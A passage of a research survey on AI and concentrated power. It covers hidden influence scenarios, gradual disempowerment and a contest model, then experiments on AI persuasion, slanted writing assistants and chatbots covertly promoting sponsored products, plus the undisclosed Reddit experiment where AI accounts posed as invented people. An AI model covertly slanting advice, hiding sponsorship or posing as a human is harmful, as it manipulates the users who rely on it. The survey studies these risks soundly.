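80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which has three of the nine seats on a council that oversees American AI development. The council's systems all run on Apex's technology and subtly favour the company, but less advanced models cannot detect the bias. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict collapse, and citizens who ask their personal AI advisers hear persuasive arguments for the merger. The proposal "dies quietly".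 This is nondecision-making in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, and few of the people involved would feel that anyone had exercised power over them.

Some epistemic interference involves no hidden actor. 80,000 Hours lists secrecy about AI development, biased AI advisers and deliberate persuasion campaigns, but also change that is too fast for people to follow. The advisers' bias might also be unintended, if they favour the companies that built them because nobody thought carefully about their training.

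80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference the least studied of its three routes to concentrated power and thinks it probably would not lead to extreme concentration on its own. It also says that the experts it consulted disagree about which route matters most. The claim that the routes reinforce each other is plausible, since the rich can buy influence and use it to protect their money. But this has been true for centuries without one family or firm ending up with everything, so the argument holds only if AI makes the cycle much stronger.

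### Disempowerment without a plot

Most people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work. This dependence gives them an incentive to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. We rarely notice it because it has always existed.

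AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens' work. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of economic output for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, workers would have nothing to withhold in a strike, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Competition would drive the change, because a firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose to one that did not, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals.

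Companies that profit from replacing people with AI have a motive to spend some of that profit on shaping policy and public attitudes in ways that help them earn more. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign as a precedent. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for a long time, but many governments eventually restricted smoking and cigarette advertising, which shows that such influence has limits.

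AI might make such campaigns harder to resist. Societies slowly learn to recognise new kinds of manipulation, as they did with spam emails. Kulveit and colleagues call this learned resistance "cultural antibodies". If AI can invent and test messages faster than people learn to recognise them, this resistance may develop too late. Concealment would help the campaigns, but the argument does not depend on it. An open advertising campaign could contribute to the same cycle, and companies might each follow their own interests without coordinating.

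Kulveit and colleagues' argument is also better support for the claim that ordinary people would lose power than for the claim that identifiable non-state actors would gain it. They think much of the lost influence might pass to AI systems rather than to a few people, leaving even company owners with less control than they expected.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, many of the existing checks on power would survive. Forethought's loyal workforces and 80,000 Hours' economic route also depend on continued progress, because both need AI to replace human cooperation on a large scale. Hidden influence could at most make that replacement easier or weaken opposition to it.

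### The case for diffusion

Forethought accepts that a small group would still struggle to take over a country if everyone had access to the same powerful capabilities, because others could keep the group in check. The opposing argument can start from this point, so the disagreement is largely about who will have access to which capabilities.

Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed models by months rather than years, so a campaign group that cannot afford the newest system can soon download a model close to the one a rich competitor was recently using. If an oil company and an environmental group can both run thousands of AI agents, their efforts may largely offset each other. 80,000 Hours treats this kind of outcome as a real possibility, suggesting that commercial competition could keep giving consumers smarter models and even out differences between people.

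Forethought replies that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap once AI speeds up its own development. Developers also use models internally for months before releasing them, so the public may be further behind than it seems. This argument is strong for cyberattacks or weapons research, where a slightly better system might find a weakness nobody else can, but weaker for persuasion. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that there is a fairly low limit to how persuasive a message can be. If so, last year's free model might write a campaign message about as well as the newest secret one.

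Someone who downloads a model also needs hardware to run it. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. This concentration matters a great deal to anyone who wants to run millions of agents or train a rival model, but less to someone who wants to generate a few hundred plausible letters to a regulator, which takes little computing power.

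A more basic requirement for offsetting is that someone opposes the influence. Abortion and immigration attract organised groups with opposing aims, but a change to the technical standard for a medical device may interest three manufacturers and almost nobody else, even if it slightly raises costs for millions of patients. Cheap AI could help patients' groups follow these changes, but only if someone thinks to look. Anyone who owns a content feed would also keep an advantage over rivals with the same AI models.

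Another reason to expect power to remain dispersed, according to 80,000 Hours, is that the people and institutions that have power today, including voters and the media, will try hard to keep it. But 80,000 Hours adds that they must be able to tell what is going on. Hidden influence makes that harder, so their resistance may be less effective against concealed attempts to take power than against open ones.

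An early lead can also disappear. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's observation that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. This is a reason to doubt that today's largest AI companies will keep their lead, but it is weaker evidence against concentration in general, because the entrepreneurs were also a small minority.

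### A contest with unequal budgets

A simple model helps to separate the parts of this dispute. The economist Gordon Tullock used it to study how competitors spend money to win favours from governments. Each actor puts in some effort, and actor i's share of the influence is

x_i^r / (sum of x^r over all actors)

where x is an actor's effort and r measures returns to scale. When r is 1, shares are proportional to effort. When r is below 1, extra effort brings less and less, perhaps because audiences tire of hearing from the same source. When r is above 1, larger efforts have a disproportionate effect.

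The voter model's long-run average has the same formula, with r equal to 1 and numbers of bots in place of effort. A tipping point resembles a contest with a high r, because a small difference in numbers can decide nearly the whole outcome.

Suppose one actor has a budget of 9 and its rival has 1. With r = 0.5, their efforts count as 3 and 1, so the larger actor gets 75%. With r = 1, it gets 90%. With r = 2, their efforts count as 81 and 1, so it gets 98.8%.

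Suppose that AI makes influence ten times cheaper for both actors. Each can then buy ten times as much effort, so every term in the formula grows by a factor of 10^r. This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out and the shares stay the same. Cheaper tools therefore do not concentrate influence if they become equally cheap for everyone. Concentration has to come from unequal access or rising returns to scale.

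The table gives the larger actor's share under several variations. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any real contest.

| Situation | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets of 9 and 1 | 75% | 90% | 98.8% |
| Costs fall tenfold for both | 75% | 90% | 98.8% |
| Costs halve for the larger actor only | 80.9% | 94.7% | 99.7% |
| Costs halve for the smaller actor only | 68.0% | 81.8% | 95.3% |
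| The larger actor faces nine rivals with 1 each | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| The larger actor poses as nine separate groups with 1 each | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A second contest, with budgets in proportion to the first result | 63.4% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

The case for diffusion looks strongest in the row with nine rivals. If AI lets in groups that previously could not afford to take part, the larger actor's share falls sharply unless returns to scale are high. An equal fall in costs could therefore still matter, mainly by changing who enters the contest.

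The row with nine separate groups shows how much concealment could help a large actor. When returns to scale are diminishing, a large actor does better by pretending to be many small ones, because people listen to each front organisation as if it were a new group. At r = 0.5, splitting into nine fronts raises the actor's share from 75% to 90%. If its rival also hides behind nine fronts, the share returns to 75%. When returns to scale are increasing, dividing its effort lowers the large actor's share, unless the fronts secretly work together closely enough to count as one.

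The last row shows the model's results for the claim that influence and wealth reinforce each other. If each side's share of one contest determines its budget for the next, a 9-to-1 advantage shrinks to about 1.7 to 1 after two contests when r is 0.5, stays the same when r is 1, and grows to 6,561 to 1 when r is 2. In this model, the cycle that 80,000 Hours and Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore leads to runaway concentration only if returns to scale are rising or something else keeps widening the gap.

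Building AI may bring rising returns. Forethought notes that frontier models have huge upfront costs and low costs for each extra customer, which favours a few large developers. That does not establish rising returns in persuasion, because a company could dominate the market for models even if sending more messages to the same voter eventually had no effect.

The model also leaves out people who are not running campaigns. Suppose r is 1, the two organised actors contribute 9 and 1 units of effort, and ordinary citizens contribute 90 by talking to each other and writing to their representatives. The larger actor then has 9% of the influence. If AI makes the organised actors ten times more productive and does nothing for the citizens, the larger actor's share rises to 47.4%, while the citizens' share falls from 90% to 47.4%. So even if competing interest groups have equal access to AI and their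 gains offset each other, AI could still shift influence away from everyone else.

Finally, the formula always divides all the influence among the actors, even though much of their effort may achieve nothing. And an actor with 90% of the influence over a trivial matter still has little power.

### What experts expect

With so little direct evidence, some researchers have turned to expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

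Experts judged the severity of each risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. They rated each risk twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as before, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

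Assuming nothing changes, the experts rated the severity of "power centralization" at an average of 3.47 out of 5, close to the highest score of 3.49. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from it at 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), or 11% with safeguards. They also agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to it.

"False information" scored 3.44, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm, but it is a poor match for hidden influence. Saeri and colleagues defined it as false or misleading information that AI systems spread inadvertently, and they listed deliberate disinformation and influence as a separate risk. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralization, 22.1% included disinformation and influence, and 21.6% included the loss of a shared sense of reality. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher than power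 centralization, at 26.8%, so no risk attracted a majority.

The survey is good evidence that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond the writers who developed these arguments, but much weaker evidence that the arguments are right. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who agree to take a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. The experts disagreed more about power centralization than about risks such as cybercrime, which they can compare with past cases.

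The confidence interval does not account for errors that the experts share. Many of them have probably read the same reports, and the Delphi method deliberately shows them each other's reasoning. The true correlation between their errors is unknown, but if it were 0.2, the average of 100 experts' estimates would be only about as precise as the average of five independent ones.

The broad categories also make the experts' answers hard to interpret. Power centralization included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and financial losses alone could meet the threshold for catastrophe. Some experts may therefore have been thinking of a hidden takeover of public debate, and others of a few companies openly becoming extremely rich. The experts also rated disinformation and power centralization as separate risks, so the 18.0% figure doesn't show how often one would lead to the other.

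## Experiments on persuasion by AI in conversation

Researchers have tested a modest version of the persuasion in Forethought's election scenario by having people chat with AI systems about politics.

In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchange text messages with a chatbot that argues for it, then rate their agreement again. Researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation, and measure the effect as the difference between the groups' average final ratings. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, so it does not mean that 10% of people switched sides.

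### Effects on policy views and votes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and shifted opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start.

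These results are mixed on who would gain from persuasive AI. Larger models were more persuasive, which favours rich developers, but ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI changed the later stages of training. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a second AI model to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

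A campaign group could run a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B on a laptop. However, the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, and few small groups could collect that much data.

Votes seem harder to shift than views on policy. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly matched 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study by Vargiu and Nai (2025), puts the effect at around 2 to 3 points out of 100. The chatbots shifted their candidate's opponents more than existing supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political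 Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 21 people who had not planned to vote for Harris said they would after talking with a chatbot that argued for her, and one in 35 switched to Trump after talking with one that argued for him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, about one in ten switched.

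The effect was even larger, at more than 10 points, when chatbots discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. This may be because fewer people had firm views about it. If so, AI persuasion would work best on issues that few people follow, where organised opposition is also weakest.

### AI against trained persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with four groups of human persuaders: 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers and 56 competitive debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people being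 persuaded were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

Compared with a neutral chat, the online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament's top performers by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. AI moved it by about 12.9. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. In these sessions, the debaters could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase could have been due to chance.

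Another experiment tested whether AI could get people to give money. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of a bonus is easier than giving money you already had, so the experiment is weak evidence about large donations.

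The setting also suited the AI. Canvassers usually work face to face, but here they had to type. To keep out AI-written text, participants could not paste in prepared answers, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no such advantage for AI. In the first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees. In the second, which covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, a newer chatbot was no more persuasive than campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

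The difference may come from how the chatbots argued. Chen and colleagues told theirs to listen, build rapport and acknowledge emotions, as good canvassers do. In the 2025 UK experiment, a similar approach persuaded people less than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Chen's first chatbot also wrote less, typically 258 words in a whole conversation, while the AI that beat the debaters averaged 294 words per reply.

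The table compares the main experiments, including how much of each effect remained when researchers contacted people again.

| Experiment | People taking part | Comparison | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | 2,306 | Chatbots for rival candidates | About 2–3 points | About a third after a month |
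| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 5,198 | Unrelated video; persuasive video | 0.36 on a five-point scale (persuasive video: 0.35) | 57% after five weeks (persuasive video: 56%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, attitudes | 4,055 | Neutral chat; human persuaders | 12.9 points (humans: 7.3) | 14% after 5–10 months (humans: 5%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donations | 2,888 | Neutral chat; canvassers | 21.3p of £1 (canvassers: 6.6p) | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |

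The 14% in the table amounts to 1.9 points. That is remarkable for a single conversation of about 14 minutes, but far too little to count as lasting control over anyone's opinions. The experiments do not show whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. The studies by Lin and by Hackenburg share several authors, so Chen's is a more independent check on the other results.

### Claims, accuracy and personal tailoring

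The favoured explanation in these studies is that a chatbot can quickly present many specific claims, and people find a large number of claims convincing.

In the 2026 experiments, debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while AI produced much longer replies in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as little and as slowly as a debater, it went from about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation to 12, and its persuasive advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how enjoyable and understanding it was fell only about half as much.

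Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This does not show why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a person cares about, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The restricted AI was both slower and briefer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of speed and length.

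The claims do not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of them were rated accurate in fact-checking, but accuracy fell when models were instructed to rely on facts and evidence. Under those instructions, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

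Lying did not seem to make the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it said more false things but persuaded no better. An operator therefore gains little by asking a model to lie, but also loses little, since people in the 2026 experiments who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

This mechanism creates a problem for anyone who wants to pass AI off as a person. In a live chat, a 300-word reply in under a second would reveal the AI. If the operator slowed it down to look human, the AI would lose its advantage over a good debater, though it would still argue about as well as one and cost far less. On a forum, where people expect long posts and can't see how quickly they were typed, the operator might not have to slow the AI down.

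Chen and colleagues had some chatbots introduce themselves as people and others as AI, and found no difference in how persuasive they were. None of these experiments tested whether hiding the client changes how persuasive a chatbot is, for example by telling only half of the participants that an oil company was paying for the conversation.

Tailoring messages to individuals has increased their persuasiveness less than many people feared. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving models a participant's initial views, age, gender and party, and training them on such details, which added 0.43 points on average. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's tailored and generic messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion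 in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Unlike the UK researchers, they also found no clear gain from interaction.

In an earlier online debating experiment, GPT-4 clearly outperformed human debaters only when it had personal details about its opponent. That experiment had 820 participants, so the small benefit of using personal details measured in the much larger UK study is probably a better guide. Campaigns may still find personal data useful for deciding whom to contact, which these experiments did not test.

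### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Everyone in the experiments above had agreed to take part in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich instead tested AI on people who thought they were arguing with other members of r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The researchers justified the work in the abstract of *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) by citing the danger that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

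The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The accounts posted more than a thousand AI-generated comments, which the researchers first reviewed for harmful content. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts that claimed to belong to a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The AI also adapted its arguments to users' previous Reddit posts, according to BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors*. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports 13 accounts, while Willison and 404 Media report dozens.

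The forum's moderators learned about the experiment when the researchers emailed them after it had ended. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking it. The moderators told the community about the experiment in late April 2025.

The study's main finding was that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The full study was never published. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university warned the lead researcher but stood by its approval of the project, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A university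 spokesperson said the researchers themselves had decided not to publish, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

The figure of three to six times is hard to rely on, partly because there is no published study, so other researchers cannot properly check the methods or the data. The measure of success was whether the person who started a discussion awarded a "delta", the forum's mark for a comment that changed their view. People who post there have invited others to change their mind, and they may give a delta for a good point without believing anything different a week later. If ordinary comments rarely earn a delta, a rate several times higher could still be low.

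The comparison with humans is also weak, because the human commenters were ordinary members, not persuaders whom the researchers had randomly assigned. They may have replied later, written less or chosen harder discussions. The invented identities make the result even harder to interpret. A comment from a supposed assault survivor may have persuaded someone because it described a personal experience that an honest chatbot could not have claimed.

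The experiment is much better evidence that a small team can operate unnoticed. The moderators run a strict forum whose members scrutinise arguments for fun, yet they did not uncover the experiment in four months. Reddit said it did not know about the experiment either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Some users may have doubted individual comments, but possibly nobody suspected a coordinated project. Of the five steps from content to control, the team managed to produce content and reach people with it, but there is no reliable measure of how many beliefs it changed.

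### Paying for attention

The Zurich accounts joined a forum where people already wanted to hear arguments, whereas most campaigns have to find an audience first. In other experiments, researchers pay participants to read and reply, but anyone who receives an unwanted political message outside a study can close it.

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to talk with a chatbot and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents to run the AI model. In their experiment, the chatbot's effect after several weeks was about 5 percentage points, so they assumed that 100 conversations would persuade five voters, at a cost of about $74 each.

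Offering people $1 to talk reduced the cost per persuaded voter to $53. Recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, reduced it to $48. By comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that unskippable YouTube adverts cost $100 per persuaded voter.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that, outside an experiment, a video advert would have only 1% of its effect while chatbots would keep their full effect. The researchers asked 12 experts to estimate the figure for the advert and used the lowest answer.

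The median expert's answer was 14%. At that rate, the adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost roughly $340 to $530. People who choose to talk with a chatbot may pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start, so 14% could be too low for chatbots. Still, these estimates do not show that chatbots are cheaper. Doubling a chatbot's effect would halve its cost per persuaded voter.

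Running the model accounted for little more than 1% of the cost of a conversation, and almost all the money went on getting people to talk. Cheaper AI would therefore reduce the cost very little. This is evidence against the idea that falling AI costs will let small groups compete with rich ones, at least when both have to pay for their audience.

It would also be hard to spend much more this way. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and Chen and colleagues estimated that reaching all of them would persuade 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote two or more messages to the chatbot.

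### An outside campaign

Suppose a campaign without its own platform or chatbot service contacts 1,000,000 people. If 2% of them engage, it gets 20,000 conversations. If 3% of those people change their view, it has persuaded 600, and if half of those changes last, 300 people remain persuaded, or about one in every 3,333 contacted.

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of any real campaign. The 2% is more than twice the share of people who wrote at least two messages after seeing the paid Meta advert. The 3% is close to the one in 35 who switched to Trump. Assuming that half the changes last is fairly generous. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with everything else unchanged.

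| Assumption changed | People with a lasting change of view |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| 0.9% engage, as with the paid Meta advert | 135 |
| 14% of changes last, as in the 2026 follow-up | 84 |
| 0.9% engage and 14% of changes last | 38 |
| 10% change their view, as in Canada and Poland | 1,000 |
| 48% change their view and 14% of changes last | 1,344 |

The 48% in the last row comes from the 2026 experiments on policy questions, in which 48% of people who opposed a position supported it after talking with AI. This row is optimistic because some of them might have changed their minds anyway, and not everyone a campaign contacts starts out opposed. The percentages from the follow-up studies are only a rough guide here because those studies measured average ratings and did not track which individuals changed sides.

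Three hundred people could decide a council seat or a close local referendum, but would rarely decide a national election. Campaign professionals told Chen and colleagues that YouTube adverts cost $50 per thousand views. At that price, contacting a million people would cost $50,000, or about $167 for each lasting change. A secret campaign would also have to approach a million strangers, any of whom might report it.

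A richer campaign could contact more people, but the most willing listeners would probably respond first, so later spending would achieve less. In the contest model, r would then be below 1, and a large budget would not by itself lead to runaway control. The case is different for a company whose assistant or feed people already use every day, because it could slant what they see without buying their attention.

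## Experiments on undisclosed slant in AI assistants and social media feeds

When a chatbot argues for a candidate, people can recognise the appeal and resist it. The owner of an assistant or a feed can influence people less visibly. A writing assistant can be set to finish people's sentences with one opinion more often than another, and a feed can put some posts at the top and others where few people scroll. These defaults change what people write or see without an open appeal to change their minds.

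### Slanted writing help

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied "latent persuasion" by AI writing assistants in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences for an imitation Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of this group, the software gave the model hidden instructions to explain why social media is good, and for the other half, why it is bad.

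People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants affected people's opinions less than their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group.

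Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed found its suggestions unbalanced. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote posts that leaned the assistant's way, so laziness doesn't explain the assistant's influence. But Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, and they made the slant as strong as they could.

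Several of the same researchers then tried more divisive topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. That would be about 12 points on the 100-point scale of the chatbot experiments, similar to the effect of chatbots that argued openly, but the comparison is rough because the questions and participants were different.

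About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the suggestions may therefore be enough to shift opinions, although people who reject every suggestion probably differ from others in further ways. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker effect when people read similar suggestions as ordinary text, so receiving them while writing seems to add to their influence. One of the researchers told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

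*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. Someone writing about working from home might accept a suggested point about long commutes because they agree with it, and then never mention the loneliness they would otherwise have written about. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, so this explanation is tentative.

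### Slanted advice on political decisions

People also ask chatbots for advice on decisions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng et al., 2024), 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each drafted a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final decision. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

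After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats on average cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in emphasis. The conservative chatbot stressed safety, and the liberal one stressed fairness.

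In another task, participants asked a chatbot about obscure topics, such as international unilateralism. Slanted chatbots moved opinions measurably in five of eight comparisons with the neutral one. But the neutral chatbot also moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support. An assistant may therefore shift opinion even if its owner wants it to be neutral.

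When asked directly, 54% of those who had used a slanted chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. That is a much larger share than in the writing experiments, perhaps because a direct question makes people suspicious. The opinions of those who noticed the bias seemed to shift as much as the opinions of those who didn't. But fewer than 200 people used slanted chatbots, so the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect from noticing the bias. Fisher and colleagues also measured opinions only immediately after the conversations.

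### Sponsored recommendations

Companies have a commercial reason to slant advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 frequent ebook readers to choose an ebook to keep from a real catalogue. They picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", then randomly assigned each reader to a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five recent models.

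The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book. A person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
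| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote the books and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Nearly all of the increase came from the instruction to promote the books. Labels and a warning hardly helped, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance.

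The chatbot was about 20 percentage points less persuasive when it had to hide its aim, perhaps because it could not praise the sponsored books as freely. It was still much more persuasive than neutral descriptions, and only 14.6% of people reported noticing any bias. A sponsor who fears exposure might well accept less persuasion in return for a lower risk of detection.

The choice mattered little to participants, which probably made them easier to steer. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of the book, most took the dollar. Someone choosing a mortgage would have more reason to check the advice. Still, learning which books were sponsored led few people to change their choice. The share who kept their book was only about 5 percentage points lower after talking to a chatbot that promoted some of the books.

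According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended adverts to the AI summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. Adverts give a company a motive to slant its assistant's answers secretly, though an advert is not itself a hidden slant. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 models, after a soft nudge from their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. It also found that users could defeat this kind of steering in twelve models by asking for a table. This is easy to do, but people who don't suspect steering have no reason to try it.

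An assistant's recommendation can also sound more like a friend's advice than an advert. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,536 answers to shopping questions. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a preference in the first person 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. This difference in style does not show that anyone had paid for the recommendations.

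### Measuring and reducing political slant

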